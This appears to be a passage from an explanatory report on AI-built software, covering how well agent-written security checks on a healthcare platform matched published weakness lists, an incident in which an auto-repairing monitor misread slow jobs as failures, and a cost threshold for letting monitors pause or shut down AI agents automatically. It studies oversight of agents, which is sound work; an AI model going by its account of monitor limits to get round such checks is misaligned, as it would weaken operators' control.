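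The healthcare platform's checks also had strengths. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with three lists of common security weaknesses and the US rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items, or 82%, although nobody on the project had consulted those references when creating them. This suggests that an untrained operator can build a fairly broad set of checks by learning from failures and asking agents to look for more. But the models had probably seen the published lists during training, which would make the result less surprising.

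The 82% also measures breadth rather than recall. A check existed for each of the 69 items, but a backup monitor that never tests a backup could count as a check. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure, and they warn that the operator, who helped create both the software and its checks, may have described them too favourably.

### When a checker can act on its own

A monitor that could make repairs caused the most serious incident on the healthcare platform. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to fix it, which disrupted the platform. If the monitor could only have sent an alert, the same mistake would have taken a few minutes of the operator's time.

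Letting a checker act without a person involves the same trade-off as letting an AI reviewer post a comment. If a correct action prevents damage $D$ and a mistaken one does damage $C$, acting automatically is worthwhile when the share of correct alarms exceeds $C/(C + D)$.

Suppose that pausing an evaluation by mistake wastes two hours of work, and that pausing it in time prevents a breach that would take 1,000 hours to clean up. An automatic pause is worthwhile if more than 0.2% of alarms are correct. If a repair saves four hours when a job has really failed but destroys eight hours of work when the job is only slow, the monitor should make repairs only if more than two thirds of its alarms are correct. It should also stop after one attempt, because a second repair based on the same mistake would repeat the damage.

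OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdowns is therefore compatible with what happened on the healthcare platform. An evaluation is one of the safest things to stop, since no customer depends on it. Stopping an agent in other settings can do damage. If a monitor had halted the online shop's agent mid-migration, the live database could have been left partly changed, and someone would have had to repair it before the shop could take orders again.
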